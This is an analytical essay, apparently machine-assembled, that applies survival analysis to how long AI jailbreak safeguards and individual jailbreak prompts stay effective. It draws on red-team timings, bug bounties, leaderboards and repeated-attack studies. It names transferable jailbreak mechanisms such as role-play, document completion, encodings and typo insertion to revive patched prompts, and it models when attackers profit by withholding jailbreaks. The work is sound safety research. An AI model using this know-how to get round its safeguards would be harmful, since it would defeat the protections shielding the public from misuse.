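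The definition of a failure can also change while failures are being counted. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based partly on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. One example is a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could have found the flaw, but it scores 0 today because every scanner detects it. If an analyst counts only jailbreaks above a fixed score, recorded breaks will become rarer as rival models catch up, and the safeguard will seem to get stronger with age even if the classifier lets just as much through. Scoring every jailbreak against the tools available on the safeguard's launch date would prevent this.

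### When did the break happen?

Even with a fixed definition, a break has several possible dates. An attacker may use a bypass secretly before any researcher discovers it, and the researcher may tell the company or a government before the public hears. For Amazon's bypass, the date of disclosure to the government is known, but the published accounts don't include the day the researchers found it, and they wouldn't show whether someone else had used it first. The end of the record is known to the minute. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a blog post named after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) logged the first failed request at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June.

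Using the disclosure date as the failure date makes lifetimes too long and can create an age effect where there is none. Suppose safeguards have a constant hazard of 0.1 per month and every break takes two months to become public. The recorded hazard is then zero for the first two months and 0.1 per month afterwards, so risk seems to rise with age. In this example, 18% of the year-old safeguards that look unbroken are already broken.

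The severity scale could add its own delay, because a jailbreak scores higher if attackers can easily obtain it. A technique a researcher keeps private may fall below the threshold until someone posts it online.

### What is getting older?

A safeguard's age also depends on which part of the system the analyst is following. Fable 5 kept its name while its safeguards changed. By 7 August, 59 days had passed since its release, and the public had been able to use it for about 40 of them. The cybersecurity classifier that came with the July relaunch was 37 days old. The biology safeguards were newer still. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had just cut their blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms.

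Counting by model version would treat all this as one 59-day-old safeguard. Counting by classifier version gives a cleaner test of the law, because a classifier that nobody has altered stays the same throughout its recorded life. But attackers face all the defences together, which at Anthropic also include refusal training, limits on access and monitoring after the fact. Part of the argument over Pliny's claim was about which of these had failed. By Anthropic's account, the hacker got past the model's refusals but left the classifiers intact, which would count as a break in a study of refusal training but not in a study of classifiers.

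Treating a developer's successive defences as one safeguard has a different problem, because a new release can be weaker than the old one. The attacks that Franco ran in full on each model succeeded 2.72% of the time against Fable 5 and 8.19% of the time against its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco attacked the successor with a different and possibly stronger model, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the gap is real, Anthropic's defences weakened with age when treated as one continuous safeguard, but if each version counts separately, a new safeguard replaced a stronger old one. A patch raises a similar problem, which models of repairable systems are meant to handle.

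### Four clocks

The obvious measure of a safeguard's age is calendar time. Age can also be measured by how much attack the safeguard has faced, in hours of expert work, number of attempts or money spent. The same record can lead to different conclusions depending on which measure is used.

Suppose 1,000 identical safeguards go live on the same day. The hazard of a break is 0.001 per hour of expert attack, however many hours of attack a safeguard has already survived. Attackers are keen at first and then lose interest.

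| Month | Expert hours spent on each unbroken safeguard | Unbroken at start of month | Broken during month | Hazard per month | Hazard per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1,000 | 330 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 200 | 670 | 121 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 100 | 549 | 52 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 50 | 497 | 24 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

By the calendar, these safeguards become eight times safer in three months. By expert hours, age makes no difference at all. The two hazards are linked by the rate of attack:

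hazard per month = hazard per hour × hours of attack per month

If the hours per month change as a safeguard ages, at most one of the hazard per hour and the hazard per month can be independent of age. The same is true of any other pair of clocks. Fable 5's bug bounty averaged about 100 attempts an hour. If a new tool raised that to 1,000 and each attempt kept the same chance of success, the hazard per hour would rise tenfold, but the hazard per attempt would not change. The hazard per dollar would depend on the tool's cost. Attackers may also stop because of expense, as Franco did with one set of attacks on Fable 5.1.

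The choice of clock also affects how much we can infer from a record without failures. The bug bounty on Fable 5 took an estimated 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. If the hazard per hour is constant and the hours of work are comparable, this result implies with 95% confidence that the half-life is above roughly 230 hours of similar effort. Three calendar days without a failure would support a much weaker conclusion.

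But an analyst can't add up hours of work across domains. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that a bypass took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Attempts aren't all equivalent either. In one of Franco's automated attacks, which made up to three rounds of tries at each request, 247 of the 477 apparent successes against Fable 5 came in the first round and few in the third. The hazard seems to fall with the number of attempts, but hidden differences between requests could produce the same pattern.

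A company deciding when to replace a classifier needs an answer in months. For testing whether age itself matters, however, attackers' effort is a better measure of age than calendar time. During Fable 5's suspension, for example, nearly three weeks passed in which the public made no attempts to break its safeguards. Effort is harder to measure, though, because nobody can log the hours of attackers who work in secret.

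### Versions that leave the record unbroken

If a break means a universal jailbreak, the lifetime of Fable 5's launch safeguards is censored at three days.

Withdrawing a model early also distorts counts of bypasses. 0DIN, which sells a tool for scanning models, reported 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5, and took the drop as a sign of progress. It also said the suspension had cut short its testing of Fable 5, which would have lowered the count even if the model were no harder to jailbreak.

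If a company retires the classifiers it expects to fail, it biases the survival estimate, a problem statisticians call informative censoring. Retiring every classifier on a fixed schedule probably avoids this bias.

For example, suppose a company has 100 unbroken safeguards, of which 20 would break next month, so the true survival rate is 80%. If it first withdraws 15 at random, about three of those would have been among the 20. That leaves 85 safeguards, of which 17 break, and the estimate is still 80%. But if its engineers can tell which safeguards are likely to break, and all 15 that they withdraw are among the 20, only five of the remaining 85 break and the estimate rises to 94%. If engineers predict breaks better the longer they have watched a safeguard, this bias grows with age, and safeguards seem less likely to break as they get older.

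The bias can also run the other way. Strict classifiers annoy users by blocking harmless requests, so a company may replace its strictest ones first, as Anthropic did when it loosened the biology safeguards. If strict classifiers are also harder to break, withdrawing them leaves the weaker ones in the record and makes survival look worse than it was.

The data can't show which of these happened, because the safeguards were withdrawn before they broke. An analyst can only calculate the lowest and highest possible survival rates. In the example, survival would be 80% if all 15 withdrawn safeguards had been about to break and 95% if none had.

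Fable 5's withdrawal is hard to classify. The government acted on a report of a bypass, which suggests that the withdrawal was linked to the safeguard's weakness. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had already made early progress towards a universal jailbreak. But an official told Axios that other companies' models didn't pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. On that reasoning, an equally weak safeguard on a less capable model would have stayed online, and its record would have continued.

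## What do red-team tests show about how long safeguards hold?

Red-team tests show that some safeguards are much stronger than others, but hardly any show whether a safeguard gets easier or harder to break as it ages. Testers usually attack a safeguard around the time of its launch and report the hours or dollars they needed. To learn about age, they would have to attack the same safeguard again months later with the same effort. Other experiments repeat a request many times and record when the model first complies. These produce survival curves, and in some the hazard falls over repeated attempts, but differences between the requests can explain the fall without any change in the model.

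### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system, and more than seven hours on the later one. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement.

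The two figures come from different systems, which the institute doesn't name, so they are evidence about strength, not age. Their ratio is an imperfect measure even of strength, because the expert broke the first system with an attack that was already public but had to invent a new one for the second. The 10 minutes for the first system therefore exclude the time someone else spent inventing the public attack.

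Each figure is also a single waiting time, and waiting times vary widely even when the hazard is constant. If two searches face the same constant hazard, the probability that the second takes at least r times as long as the first is 1/(1 + r). Seven hours is 42 times 10 minutes, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about 2% of the time. The second system was probably harder to break, but it's difficult to say how much harder, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first hazard to the second runs from about 1 to about 1,600, assuming each hazard is constant.

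Safeguards of similar age vary widely in strength. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reported that recent models from some providers took about 30 minutes to break, while those from others took about five hours. The institute attributes the gap mostly to how much effort each company put into its defences. In data from a public attack competition, a model's general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. If these systems were pooled, the hazard would fall with age because the weaker safeguards would tend to break first.

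The 2026 figures are for cybersecurity, so they don't continue the biology series. Davies's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* identifies the model as GPT-5.5 and says the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version, so there is no second timing to show how much the update helped.

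The institute's work on the next model, GPT-5.6, comes closest to following one safeguard over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds in which the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI tried to fix them. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours, and expected more testing to turn up similar ones. If each fix had made the next break much harder, later jailbreaks should have taken longer to find. The system card doesn't give the times for each round, so this can't be checked, but the earlier fixes didn't stop the institute from finding universal jailbreaks in later rounds.

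The testers also had help that a real attacker wouldn't have. As they worked, they could see the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, the exact wording of its policy and the classifiers' verdicts. They presumably learned the system better with every round, which would have shortened their times and could have offset a real gain from the fixes.

OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks gave a more favorable result. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip. The best jailbreak it found succeeded on 10% of a set of cyber tasks at first and on none after further fixes. This is good evidence that OpenAI stopped that jailbreak, but little evidence about whether the safeguards would stop a new one.

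The attackers in these tests were improving. Davies says the team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. Times of six or seven hours in both 2025 and 2026 could mean that safeguards hadn't changed, or that stronger safeguards were facing stronger attackers.

These results don't give a monthly hazard, because many of the breaks happened before launch, when the safeguard's public age was zero, and the published accounts don't give precise dates for most of the others. Adding cases from the news would make safeguard lifetimes look too short, because the press covers safeguards that are broken within days but usually not those that nobody breaks. There are too few dated cases here to correct for that bias.

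### Thousands of hours and one universal jailbreak

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules about allowed and forbidden content, have survived much longer attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. But the prototype blocked too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a more lenient version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. In about 3,700 hours of attacks by 339 people, one participant found a universal jailbreak and another came close.

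In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that 1,700 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak of a successor that uses less compute. The table also includes the Fable 5 bug bounty. For each result, it gives the shortest half-life compatible with the data at 95% confidence, assuming a constant hazard per hour.

| Test | Hours of attack | Universal jailbreaks | Half-life, in hours of attack |
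|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype classifiers | 3,000 | 0 | Above 690 |
| Public challenge, 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | Above 540 |
| Successor, 2026 | 1,700 | 0 | Above 390 |
| Fable 5 bounty, 2026 | 1,000 | 0 | Above 230 |

The lower bound on half-life is higher for the system that somebody broke than for either of the newer systems, which had no breaks. That doesn't make the older system stronger, because when breaks are this rare, the bound mostly reflects how long people kept trying. A company therefore can't show that its new classifier beats its old one by reporting zero breaks in a shorter test.

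Adding up hours across people also assumes that one attacker's first hour is as likely to produce a break as another's fortieth. In the prototype test, the average participant spent about 16 hours. If breaking the classifiers takes 40 hours of study by one person, 183 people could each give up after 16 hours without finding anything, and the pooled total would still look reassuring. The hazard would rise steeply with each attacker's own effort but appear near zero in the pooled data. A record of how many hours each person had worked when they succeeded or gave up would reveal this.

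These tests measure how well a safeguard withstands a given amount of attack effort. Anthropic also changed the classifiers between tests, so the series tracks the company's defence programme rather than the ageing of a single safeguard.

### How a count of zero becomes a price

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, measures safeguard strength in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same 1,000 randomly assembled candidate jailbreaks against each model. A candidate counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any one of five domains. To save money, they first tried each candidate on eight requests per domain and continued only if it succeeded on at least half.

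The testers found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family. The average amount spent per jailbreak was $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. An average can't be calculated for the two models with no jailbreaks, so the leaderboard gives a lower bound of about $14,200.

The bound rests on a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. Suppose every random candidate has the same small chance p of being universal. The chance of finding none among n candidates is

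(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

The chance that all n candidates fail drops below 5% when np is above about 3, because e^(−3) is roughly 0.05. After 1,000 failures, we can be 95% confident that p is below 3 in 1,000. At that rate, an attacker drawing candidates at random would have to test about 330 on average to find one that works. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing one candidate gives the attacker's average cost in dollars. Timm and colleagues use a fuller formula that allows for cheap early screening and for candidates that are near-copies of each other. Where they found no jailbreak, they used 3 in place of the number of successes.

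The $58 and $278 aren't on the same scale as this bound. The fuller formula, which allows a fair comparison, gives $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini in the four domains where each model failed, so the gap is still very large.

Timm and colleagues interpret the bound as the least an attacker would have to spend, but the rule of three puts a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker can pay less. If the hazard per dollar is constant and the average cost is $14,200, half of all attackers would succeed before spending $9,900. The bound is also the same for every model and domain with a count of zero, including biology for Grok and Gemini, so it can't be used to rank them.

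Some of the zeros for biology may be due to grading errors. In a check against human judgements, the automated grader missed 24% of the responses that humans counted as successful jailbreaks, and a third of those in biology. If it always missed a third, even a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The check used a deliberately balanced mix of responses, so the grader may miss a smaller share of responses from the strongest jailbreaks. Grok 4.3, an earlier model, did have ten universal jailbreaks in biology under the same system.

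Tests of GPT-5.6 show how much the effort needed to break a safeguard depends on the attacker. The AI Security Institute broke the model's cyber safeguards within hours during testing before launch, while Timm and colleagues found no working attack after launch, even with another 500 candidates an expert had put together. OpenAI's fixes may explain part of the difference, but the method probably matters more, since the leaderboard leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore calls the results "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

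The leaderboard contains two comparisons between older and newer models, but neither isolates age. Grok 4.3 had ten biological jailbreaks and Grok 4.5 had none, but Grok 4.5 had as many or more in the other domains. Timm and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 about ten weeks after the date of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (23 April 2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol within about ten days of its system card. They found no universal jailbreaks in either model, so the results don't show which was stronger. Even if one had failed, the difference could have come from the design of the safeguards rather than their age.

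### Ten tries at the same request

Age can also mean the number of attempts a safeguard has resisted. Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, gave 60 harmful prompts to three small models that run on a laptop. Each model received each prompt up to ten times, with the same wording and in a new conversation each time, until a separate judge model classified an answer as harmful.

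The hazard fell for Phi-3 Mini and was "largely constant" for the other two, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. The published survival figures imply these counts:

| Model | Broken in tries 1–5 | Broken in tries 6–10 | Never broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 26 of 60 | 5 of 34 | 29 |
| Llama 3.2 | 5 of 60 | 1 of 55 | 54 |
| Qwen3 | 2 of 60 | 2 of 58 | 56 |

If every prompt had the same constant hazard, about 15 of Phi-3's remaining 34 prompts would have broken in the second five tries, but only five did. The flat hazards for Llama and Qwen are much less certain. Llama had only six breaks, five of them in the first half, and Qwen had four. With so few breaks, a falling hazard could easily look flat, or a flat one could look like it was falling.

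Every try starts a new conversation, so the model has no memory of earlier ones, and nobody retrains it in between. A prompt with a chance q of getting a harmful answer therefore has the same hazard, q, at every try. This makes the early peak for Phi-3 unlikely to be the "critical window where safety guardrails weaken" that Topol suggests.

The fall must come from hidden differences between prompts, since Phi-3 answered some almost at once and refused others every time. Sorting the prompts by subject doesn't remove the fall. Among the 20 prompts about misinformation, the safeguard broke on 15 in the first five tries, but on only one of the remaining five after that.

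Some of the recorded breaks may also be errors by the judge, whose labels differed from human labels on 17% of a separate set of examples. If the judge sometimes labels a refusal as a harmful answer, every prompt has a small constant chance of a recorded break on each try, even if the model would never answer it.

### Deriving the falling hazard

With many more tries, the differences between prompts produce a predictable curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, start from the same assumption, that each prompt has its own fixed chance of a safe answer. They show that the share of prompts still unbroken after a large number of tries, k, is approximately

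S(k) ≈ C k^(−ν) e^(−μk)

where C, ν and μ are constants. To see where this comes from, write each prompt's hazard as μ + x, where μ is the hazard of the safest prompts and x is how far a given prompt is above it. A prompt survives k tries with probability e^(−(μ+x)k). After many tries only prompts with a small x are left, so what matters is how common those are. Suppose the share of prompts with an excess below x is proportional to x^ν when x is small. The average survival is then proportional to

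e^(−μk) ∫ x^(ν−1) e^(−xk) dx

Substituting u = xk takes a factor of k^(−ν) outside the integral and leaves a constant behind, which gives the formula for S(k). The group's hazard is again the rate at which −ln S(k) grows with k:

−ln S(k) = −ln C + ν ln k + μk

hazard after k tries ≈ ν/k + μ

The ν/k term fades as the easier prompts break and leave the group. The μ term remains because even the safest prompts have some chance of failing. For example, with ν = 0.5 and μ = 0.001, the hazard is about 0.051 per try after 10 tries, 0.006 after 100 and 0.0015 after 1,000, and then levels off near 0.001. Under this same model, a safeguard would seem to harden rapidly over the first hundred tries but follow something close to Van Valen's law over the last few thousand.

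Halder and colleagues found that μ was close to zero when they sent harmful requests without attack text, so some prompts were almost perfectly safe and the hazard kept falling. Adding attack text made survival fall much faster on a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, as it would if even the safest prompts had a real chance of failing. A stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, still followed the slower curve under attack.

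*Escaping Alignment* (2026) offers a different explanation for the exponential part of such curves. Any experiment uses a limited number of prompts, and after enough tries only the hardest one is left. That prompt has a constant hazard, so the end of the curve is exponential even if the model has no general floor. A larger set would probably include harder prompts, so the levelling off would come later. *Escaping Alignment* also disputes that ν is constant. In its data, the corresponding exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 somewhere between a hundred and a thousand tries, and showed no sign of settling.

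Small samples of safeguards would have the same problem. If an analyst follows 20 classifiers until one or two remain, the late part of the record describes only those. A constant hazard in that part wouldn't show that classifiers in general stop hardening or that weak ones have stopped dropping out.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) studies how well AI agents resist a series of attack strategies, using a statistical model that gives each harmful request its own baseline hazard. The model estimates the effect of factors such as the attacker's language by comparing attempts at the same request, so differences between requests don't distort these estimates. But because the baselines can take any shape, this method alone can't explain why a hazard falls from one attempt to the next.

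### When earlier attempts stay in the conversation

Repeated attempts within one conversation aren't independent, because the model can read everything that came before. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) studied nine models over 36,951 conversation turns. A model first answered a factual question correctly, then faced up to eight follow-ups that pressed it to change its answer, for instance by appealing to an expert or to popular opinion. The study counted the first wrong answer as a failure, so its failure rates describe whether models stick to correct answers under pressure and don't apply to jailbreaks.

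The risk wasn't constant from turn to turn. Li and colleagues found that the statistical models that fit best allowed the risk to accelerate late in the conversation. Hidden differences between questions can't produce a rising risk, so if the acceleration is real, either the conversation itself made the AI model more likely to fail as it went on or the later follow-ups were more persuasive.

An abrupt change of subject between one follow-up and the next raised the risk sharply, whereas conversations that had drifted a long way in total were less likely to fail. Li and colleagues take the second result as a sign that models adapt as a conversation goes on. But survival may partly explain the drift, because some of their statistical models use the total drift over a whole conversation, and a conversation that lasts longer has more time to drift. Similarly, an old genus in the fossil record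 may seem to have become robust through its long history, when it simply had to survive to have one.

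## How long does a single jailbreak keep working?

Jailbreak prompts that people post online often stop working within months, and many fail at once when a company releases a new version of its model. The techniques behind them last much longer. Researchers can't reliably estimate a half-life for either, because they have mostly retested old jailbreaks on a few model versions released months apart.

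A jailbreak's lifetime depends mainly on how quickly the company patches it. A safeguard's lifetime depends on how quickly attackers find jailbreaks, because the safeguard breaks when someone finds the first one, however briefly it works. Suppose attackers find two jailbreaks a month, at random times, and each works for three months on average. Then an average of six are working at any moment, and the chance that none is working is e^(−6), or 0.25%. If the company patches three times faster, an average of two are working at any moment, and attackers still have a working jailbreak 86% of the time. Either way, the first break comes after about two weeks on average. A safeguard can therefore have a working jailbreak almost all the time even though each one eventually stops working. Davies reported that the AI Security Institute's team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test.

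### The same prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5

In *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites over the previous year. They sorted the prompts into families with similar wording, then tested 55 prompts from the 11 largest families and 129 from smaller ones on three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from different dates. They counted an attempt as successful if the model answered a forbidden question.

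| Version | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% |

Almost nothing changed between March and June, and then most of the prompts failed together. A half-life fitted to the average success rate for the large families would be nearly ten years for the first interval and under two months for the second. Average success isn't the same as the share of prompts still working, but a constant half-life clearly doesn't fit this pattern, which looks much more like a hazard that depends on the date.

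The November version seems to have reacted to the prompts' wording rather than to the harm in the questions. It answered forbidden questions as often as before when they came without a jailbreak, but it refused even "1 + 1" when Shen and colleagues attached it to one of the failed prompts. They had included the earliest and latest prompt from each large family. Comparing those two groups on the November version would directly test whether older jailbreaks are more likely to fail, but the published averages combine them.

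A prompt that fails on a new version may still work for anyone who can use an old one. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) note in *Robustness Over Time* that developers who asked OpenAI for GPT-3.5 without specifying a version got the June one until 16 February 2024. OpenAI then moved them straight to a newer release, skipping the November version. Liu and colleagues also found that the newer release resisted three automated attack methods less well than the November version had. Those methods write new attacks, so this doesn't show that the old prompts worked again. It does show that a company can lose protection it once had, so a jailbreak that has stopped working could work again, whereas an extinct species can't return.

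Shen and colleagues also found that people kept posting small families of prompts for 42 days on average and large ones for 208. These figures are unreliable as lifetimes, because a family with more prompts has more chances of an early first post and a late last one, and people were still posting two of the 11 largest families in the last two weeks of the record. Posting is also a poor guide to whether a prompt works. The best-known family, which tells ChatGPT to play a character called DAN who can "do anything now", last appeared in the record on 11 October 2023, when the default version of ChatGPT was still the one on which two-thirds of attempts succeeded.

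### A filter that stayed the same while the prompts changed

Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, but a company can update a separate filter every week. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested how much such updates help. They collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from ten months of 2023 and trained a filter on the first month's data. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

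They also retrained a copy of the filter every week, using its own verdicts as labels instead of paying people to check them. When both filters were set to block 0.1% of harmless requests by mistake, the original missed about 4% of jailbreaks and the retrained copy missed 0.3%. This is close to the comparison of old and new safeguards needed to test Van Valen's law. The result suggests that a filter becomes easier to get past as it ages if nobody updates it.

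One reason for caution is that the updated filter had more training data as well as newer data. Most of the attacks were also simulated. Piet and colleagues drew them from 76 prompts on JailbreakChat, favouring those whose votes were high or rising rapidly, so changes in the attacks reflect the prompts' popularity, not whether they still worked on any model. They also assumed that attackers weren't trying to beat the filter.

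Self-labelling worked because new jailbreaks mostly resembled old ones. This counts against the Red Queen argument, which depends on new kinds of attack continuing to appear. But the record covers only ten months of 2023, and Piet and colleagues expected the method to fail against completely new attacks. They built a second detector to catch these, and it caught some unfamiliar attacks that the first detector had missed despite weekly updates.

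### Old attacks on newer models

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reran 11 published attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, especially within the same family. This may be because developers patched the vulnerabilities, which is the more obvious explanation, or because the attacks were suited only to the older models.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) helps separate the two. Mitra used an automated search to evolve jailbreak prompts against each of four generations of Google's Gemma models, then replayed each set on the other three. The prompts got harmful answers 12.3% to 33.7% of the time from the generation they were evolved against, but 1.4% to 7.9% of the time from the others.

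Patches can't explain most of that drop. If they did, attacks evolved on newer generations should still work on Gemma 1, which never received the later patches, but they succeeded there at most 7.9% of the time. Requests with no jailbreak succeeded 5.2% of the time on Gemma 1, so the replayed attacks added little, though this comparison is rough because the mix of requests differed. The search had found prompts that exploited quirks of one model. It also kept the prompts that happened to score best on that model, which inflates the original success rate. Mitra ran only three searches per generation, and a larger judge model confirmed only 74% of the harmful answers it rechecked.

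Comparing a new test result with the success rate in an old paper is even riskier. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) scored eight attacks on three models using three methods, which gave average success rates of 68.3%, 26.8% and 20.0%. A jailbreak's success rate could therefore appear to fall by more than two-thirds just because the scoring changed. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that some of its attacks are several years old and may have been tested on weaker models, and that researchers have used different criteria for success.

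Publishing a jailbreak may shorten how long it keeps working. One jailbreak method, GCG, adds computer-generated strings of characters to a request. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that after researchers released a set of GCG attacks, the attacks' success rate on GPT models had fallen to about 5% by June 2024, probably because of safety patches.

### Prompt, family or mechanism?

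Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to do badly in their leaderboard tests, because companies patch the ones that circulate widely. They wrote that "what transfers is the underlying mechanism", once someone adapts it to a new prompt. They assembled their attacks from 67 building blocks, such as role-play, half-finished documents for the model to complete, and text encodings. These allow more than 100 million combinations, too many to patch one at a time.

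The GPT-3.5 prompts support this. When Shen and colleagues put typos into 5% of the words, average success on the November version rose from 10.3% to 38.8%, recovering about half of what the prompts had lost since March. The other half may not have come back because OpenAI's update also dealt with part of the mechanism.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though some of it is weak. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 attacks from the papers that described them, and 20 succeeded at least half the time on six or more of ten models. Researchers tend to publish attacks that work, so a typical attack would probably do worse. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks found on the chatbot Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal changes, but it didn't measure the rate.

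A jailbreak mechanism can also become less effective and then recover. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), requests rewritten to be more persuasive succeeded 3.00% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. As in Franco's tests, a change of attacking model may explain part of the increase.

A family of jailbreaks such as DAN is the closest counterpart of a species, because its members descend from one another, it has a first and last appearance, and it can die out. A single prompt is more like an individual animal, since people copy it, alter it and pass the variants on. A mechanism such as role-play is more like an order of mammals. Mechanisms matter most to a defender, because an attacker whose prompt has been patched may only need to add a few typos to make it work again, but they die out so rarely that there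 are hardly any extinctions to count.

The choice of unit can change the answer. Suppose every prompt has a constant hazard of 0.5 per month and, while it works, inspires new working variants at the same rate. Only 0.25% of prompts last a year, and age makes no difference to their risk. A family that starts with one prompt dies when its last variant does, and its chance of surviving t months is

S(t) = 1/(1 + 0.5t)

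About 14% of families last the first year, and 54% of those last the second. Older families seem harder to eliminate because the survivors have usually gained prompts, even though no prompt has become harder to patch. The survival curve is the same as for the gamma mixture of strong and weak safeguards, with a = 1 and b = 2 months. The calculation assumes that prompts fail independently, but a release like the November version of GPT-3.5, which stopped most prompts at once, could eliminate large and small families together.

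### Attackers who wait

These studies cover only jailbreaks that somebody revealed, and attackers have reasons to keep the best ones private. Shen and colleagues found one family, which they named "Anarchy", that took 109 days to spread from Discord to prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

A July 2026 essay, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, considers attackers who delay using a jailbreak at all. A more capable model is more useful to a criminal, so a jailbreak that still works next year may be worth more then. But the company might patch it first. In the essay's model, the chance that the jailbreak still works halves every h months. Its value starts at one unit and grows by another unit each time AI capability doubles, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting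 Δ months is

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Waiting pays as long as the value grows faster, in proportion, than the chance of survival shrinks. The value grows at a proportional rate of 1/(τ + Δ) and the chance shrinks at ln 2/h. Setting the two equal gives the best delay:

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative

A jailbreak's average lifetime is h/ln 2, so the attacker should wait one average lifetime minus one doubling time. The essay takes the doubling time, τ, as 4.3 months, based on the evaluation group METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete.

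| Half-life h | Best delay | Chance it still works | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

The essay assumes a constant half-life without measuring it, and the only lifetime figure it cites is for software exploits. The fall in jailbreak success on GPT-3.5 between March and November 2023 implies a half-life of about three months, which would leave no reason to wait. But those prompts were public, and a company can't deliberately patch a private prompt it has never seen.

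The 13-month figure also depends on value growing linearly. If value doubled with each doubling of capability, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life longer than 4.3 months would always gain by waiting longer. The essay acknowledges that value might grow faster than it assumes, or level off.

In practice, the gains and losses from waiting to use a jailbreak both tend to come with a new model. If the next model would double a jailbreak's value, waiting is worthwhile only if the jailbreak has a better than even chance of working on that model. Most finely tuned prompts don't have that good a chance. Mitra's Gemma 3 attacks succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2.4% on Gemma 4. A mechanism that an attacker can adapt is much more worth saving than a finely tuned prompt.

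Withholding a jailbreak, like any delay in disclosure, makes safeguards look longer-lived than they are, but it also hides some breaks permanently. Suppose 1,000 safeguards each have a hazard of 0.1 per month, and whoever first breaks one waits 13 months before using the jailbreak. After 13 months, attackers have broken 727 safeguards, but none of these breaks are public. After two years, they have broken 909, but only about 315 breaks are public, because more than half of the saved jailbreaks stop working before anyone uses them. This is an extreme case in which every attacker waits and nobody else finds a jailbreak. In practice, paid red-teamers usually report what they find, and some hackers want credit immediately.

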